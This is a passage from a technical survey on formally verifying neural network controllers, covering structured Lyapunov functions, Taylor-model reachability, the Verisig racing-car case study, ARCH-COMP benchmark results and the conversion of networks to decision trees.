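Adding hidden layers increased verification time much more than it enlarged the certified region. On a cart-pole with γ_V = 1, checking the decrease condition took 13 seconds with one hidden layer of 128 units, 29 seconds with two and 78 seconds with three, while the certified region grew from 5.36% of the box to 5.40% and then 5.43%.

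### Building more structure into V

If the Lyapunov function V is positive by construction, the verifier only has to check the decrease condition. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) compares several ways to construct such a V. The neural versions of V had between 321 and 342 parameters, and all the policies had 177.

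The most successful neural version was the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet:

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that can shrink or stretch the distance between two states only within fixed limits. The distance between G(x) and G(y) is always between μ and ν times the distance between x and y. V therefore lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖². The lower bound makes V positive away from the target, and the two bounds together prevent its sublevel sets from becoming too elongated.

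Ledesma Martin and Pauli used mixed-integer programming to verify a box of states and then tried to extend the proof outward in rings without retraining. The table gives the average certified areas over five runs.

| Form of V | Pendulum | Pendulum, extended | Path following | Path following, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Convex network plus absolute values | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
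| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary network plus absolute values | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

The PLNet's advantage is more likely to come from the limits on the shape of V than from guaranteed positivity. An ordinary network with absolute values added also guarantees positivity, but it had the smallest average regions on both systems. The simple quadratic function did well, with the second-largest regions on the pendulum and by far the largest extended region for path following.

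The extra structure did not make the whole process faster. For the pendulum, training, verification and extension took 259 seconds on average with the PLNet, 243 with the ordinary network and 159 with the quadratic function. The PLNet needed one round of verification, compared with about five for the ordinary network, but each round took longer, probably because squaring the output of G gives the mixed-integer program a quadratic objective.

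Ledesma Martin and Pauli also varied ν while keeping μ at 0.5, with one run for each setting. On the pendulum, reducing ν from 16 to 1 increased the extended region from 232 to 1,511. For path following, the final phase of training and verification took 867 seconds with ν = 16 and 45 to 50 seconds with the smaller values. The tightest limits gave the largest regions on both systems, but Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that overly tight limits can prevent the network from representing a valid Lyapunov function.

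## A racing car and two control benchmarks: when the network is not the main cost

In 2019, researchers tried to prove that a small self-driving racing car would not get too close to the walls of a corridor. The neural network accounted for only about 10% of the verification time. Most of the rest went to the model of the car's sensor and the equations of its motion, which would remain even if the network were much smaller.

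### How reachable sets grow over many steps

The property covers a run of seven seconds, so it calls for step-by-step reachability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the loop that most tools share. It starts with the set of possible initial states and repeats three steps for each control period:

1. Compute a set that contains every control input the network can produce for the current set of states.
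2. Compute a set that contains every state the system can pass through during the period under those inputs.
3. Use the possible states at the end of the period as the next current set.

The simplest tools represent each set only by its range, such as a box. This loses the connection between the state and the input, which is why the intervals kept widening in the earlier example with dx/dt = x + u and the policy u = −2x.

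Other tools use Taylor models, which express the current state as a polynomial in the initial state x₀ plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In the example, the polynomial after k steps is 0.9ᵏx₀, which preserves the cancellation between x and u.

The error interval can still grow. If the tool's polynomial for the network is wrong by up to 0.01, each step of 0.1 seconds adds 0.001 to the error, and interval arithmetic multiplies the existing error by 1.3. The error is ±0.04 after ten steps, ±0.63 after twenty and ±8.7 after thirty, although the true range is ±0.04. A Taylor model therefore delays the problem but does not remove it. Splitting the initial set helps because a polynomial is more accurate on a smaller set.

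Wang and colleagues say that Taylor models can handle larger initial sets and longer horizons than ranges alone, but often take more computation.

### The car, the corridor and the sensor

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, modelled a one-tenth-scale car in a corridor with right-angled turns. The state consists of the position (p, q), the speed v and the heading θ. With their measured constants, the equations are approximately

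dp/dt = v cos θ, dq/dt = v sin θ, dv/dt = −1.633(v − 2.4), dθ/dt = v tan δ / 0.45.

The throttle is constant, so the car approaches a speed of 2.4 metres per second. The network chooses only the steering angle δ, between −15 and 15 degrees, ten times per second. A 7-second run has 70 control steps, enough for the car to take the first turn and reach roughly the middle of the next corridor. The car can start anywhere in an interval 20 centimetres wide, and it must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls.

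The network receives distances from a LiDAR instead of the state. A LiDAR is a sensor that measures how far laser rays travel before they hit something. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the networks used only 21, 41 or 61.

The verifier therefore needs a model of the sensor. If a wall is a distance d away and a ray makes an angle φ with the perpendicular to the wall, the reading is d/cos φ. The reading is very sensitive to φ when the ray is almost parallel to the wall. For a wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about 3 millimetres at φ = 10° and by 27 centimetres at φ = 75°.

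The verifier also has to determine which wall each ray hits, and near a corner there are four possible walls. If a ray hits one wall from some states in the current set and a different wall from others, the verifier must follow each case separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig because they could not encode this sensor model in other tools. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018) had shown how to treat the network as part of the physical system. The method works because the sigmoid function σ solves a differential equation. If y starts at ½ and follows dy/dt = zy(1 − y) for one unit of artificial time, it ends at σ(z). Verisig can thus turn the network into a hybrid system, which switches between several sets of differential equations. A program called Flow* then computes Taylor models for the network, the sensor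 and the car.

### Verification times for 64 and 128 units

All the networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh units. Ivanov and colleagues trained them with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The reward included a penalty for large steering angles on straight sections, to encourage smooth policies.

They divided the starting interval into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and used pieces of 0.2 or 0.1 centimetres if the proof failed. The times in the table are average seconds per piece.

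| Training | Width | Rays | Controllers with times | Network time | Total time | Average paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 347–355 | 4,122–4,126 | 1.2–1.3 |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | – | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 553–853 | 4,731–8,641 | 2.2–2.8 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 197–355 | 3,760–5,954 | 1.6–1.8 |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 of 1 | 634 | 11,915 | 2.2 |
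| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 61 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |
| TD3 | 128 | 61 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |

Eight of the 16 controllers have verification times. Verification of another seven did not finish within ten hours, even on the smallest pieces, and the software crashed on the remaining one. The proof for the 41-ray controller is incomplete because two of its 100 pieces were still being verified after 24 hours.

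A complete proof took far longer than the times in the table. The fastest controller needed 40 pieces and about 42 hours of computation in total. The two DDPG controllers each needed 100 smaller pieces and about 115 hours per controller. An 80-core machine could process many pieces at the same time.

Analysing the network took between 5% and 12% of the total proof time. A smaller network with the same behaviour could therefore have reduced that time by at most 12%, provided that the reachable sets and paths stayed the same.

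With TD3 and 21 rays, the 128-unit controllers were often faster to verify than the 64-unit ones. This seems to be mainly because they had fewer paths. Total time divided by the average number of paths was about 2,200 to 3,200 seconds for 64 units and 2,400 to 3,400 for 128 units. With DDPG, however, none of the 128-unit controllers passed, so width alone does not predict the result.

### Why smoothness can matter more than size

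Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a large, smooth network may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. In simulations, two of the DDPG controllers that were difficult or impossible to verify produced very different trajectories from nearby starting points. The TD3 controllers they plotted for comparison were much less sensitive.

A simple calculation shows how sensitivity affects the sets. Suppose the next state is x + 0.1u and the policy is a straight line with a slope of magnitude L. If the verifier keeps only ranges, the set widens by a factor of 1 + 0.1L per step, which depends on the slope but not on the number of units. Over 70 steps, the set becomes about 30 times wider for L = 0.5 and 790 times wider for L = 1.

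A Taylor model can remove much of this excess if the policy brings trajectories together, but not if they actually spread apart, because the reachable set must contain all of them. For the car, a wider set also means that more rays could hit more than one wall, which creates more paths to verify. Removing units can therefore slow verification if the smaller network reacts more sharply.

### Tests on the real car

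Ivanov and colleagues also drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray controllers. They first covered most of the reflective surfaces, since a reflected ray makes a wall seem to disappear. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs. The seven verified controllers succeeded in 91% of their runs and the other five in 90%, so this test does not show that the verified controllers were safer.

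With the reflective surfaces uncovered, the TD3 controllers succeeded in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG controllers in only 22. Of the two verified DDPG controllers, one succeeded in none of its ten runs and the other in two, while two unverified ones each succeeded in eight. The proofs did not cover these conditions because the sensor model did not include reflections.

### Later work on sensors

The 2019 times were measured with an older version of Verisig. Later tools, including Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express, pass Taylor models through the network layer by layer. Wang and colleagues report that POLAR-Express was the fastest and most precise of the seven tools they compared on systems with up to 12 state variables.

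Better network analysis does not solve the sensor problem. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) avoid modelling the sensor. A separate neural network estimates the state from images or LiDAR readings, and they use recorded runs to bound its error with 95% confidence. The verifier only has to check state estimates within these bounds. This gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof for every possible sensor reading.

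In the Mountain Car benchmark, a weak engine must rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. The controller had only two hidden layers of 16 units, but Verisig took between 48 and 283 hours to cover 90 steps. The times varied because the error bounds differed between runs, while the controller stayed the same.

Verification took about 48 hours with bounds that varied with time. It took at least 96 hours with bounds that varied with the car's position, because a reachable set that crosses a border between two position ranges splits into separate branches. However, the position-based bounds could give tighter results. With seven position ranges, the widths of the reachable sets over all steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best time-based bounds.

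Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by grouping similar sets and enclosing each group in one larger set. Fewer branches take less time, but the larger sets make the result less precise. They also applied this method to a racing car with a neural LiDAR system, although the car used a conventional PID controller instead of a neural one.

### What the 2025 and 2026 competitions achieved

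An annual competition compares tools for verifying closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools and 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four of these tools on the same benchmarks and hardware. None of the networks has more than 12 inputs, whereas the racing car's controller takes 21 to 61 laser readings.

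The table shows some of the 2026 results, with times in seconds.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × width | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
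| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |

Each tool verified a 500-unit network in about ten seconds or less, while some smaller networks took minutes or remained unverified. The two navigation controllers give the clearest comparison because they have the same architecture and must satisfy the same property. The standard one was trained on single points and the robust one on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

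The attitude and quadrotor controllers are similar in size to the racing car's, and CORA verified both in well under a minute. This suggests that current tools can verify controllers of this size over dozens of steps, at least when there is no branching sensor model.

Some recent progress is unrelated to the networks. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach reduced its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries it uses for the physical system.

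Two benchmarks remain especially difficult. In the first, a spacecraft approaching another must obey a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. The dynamics are linear and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 units, but no tool has verified the full problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit.

In the second benchmark, CartPole, a controller balances a pole by moving a cart. It updates every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 control steps. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after reducing each side of the initial set to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues say that the frequent control steps may make the reachable sets too large for most tools.

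### Turning a network into a decision tree

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) makes verification faster without changing the policy by converting a ReLU controller into a decision tree, which chooses an action by applying yes-or-no tests to the state. The verifier uses the tree, while the machine can still use the network.

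The method applies to controllers that choose the action with the highest output. It builds the tree from the top with three rules:

1. If a ReLU unit can be either on or off for the states that reach a node, split them according to the sign of the unit's input.
2. If every unit is fixed but more than one action can still have the highest output, split them by comparing two outputs.
3. If only one action is possible, end the branch with that action.

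Linear programs test whether each branch contains any states, so the tree leaves out impossible on-off combinations.

In a small example, the network has one hidden unit, relu(x₁), and its three outputs are 0.001, 0 and relu(x₁). The tree first tests whether x₁ is positive and, if it is, whether x₁ is greater than 0.001. It returns the third action if both tests pass and the first action otherwise. A formula for the tree needs variables only for the state and the action, while a formula for the network also needs one for the hidden unit.

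For a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions, the size of the tree grows at most polynomially with the network's width. The exponent grows with the number of inputs and layers, as in the earlier bounds on linear regions. All the conversions in the experiments took less than a minute.

Chang and colleagues tested MountainCar controllers ranging from a single hidden unit to two hidden layers of 32 units, on a version of the problem with two state variables and three actions. Their CartPole problem had four state variables and two actions, and the controllers had one or two hidden layers of 8 units. Using the tree made step-by-step verification up to 21 times faster for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole. The tree saved more time for networks with more layers, although the trees for those networks were also larger.

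The smaller saving for CartPole may be partly due to its extra state variables, which made the trees grow faster. The conversion also leaves the dynamics unchanged, so the verifier still has to analyse them at every step.

Chang and colleagues also tried to verify the whole run at once. This avoids the errors that build up between steps, but the formula must contain a copy of the controller and the dynamics for every step. For CartPole, every check of more than ten steps failed to finish within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). With the step-by-step method, they ran the analysis for 25 steps.

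The horizon was also the main obstacle for the smallest MountainCar controller, which had a single hidden unit. Verifying the whole run at once took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps with the network, or 64 with the tree. The tree has only three leaves, but 64 steps allow up to 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, sequences of leaves. The same solver could cover 200 steps, even with much larger networks, by analysing one or two steps at a time.
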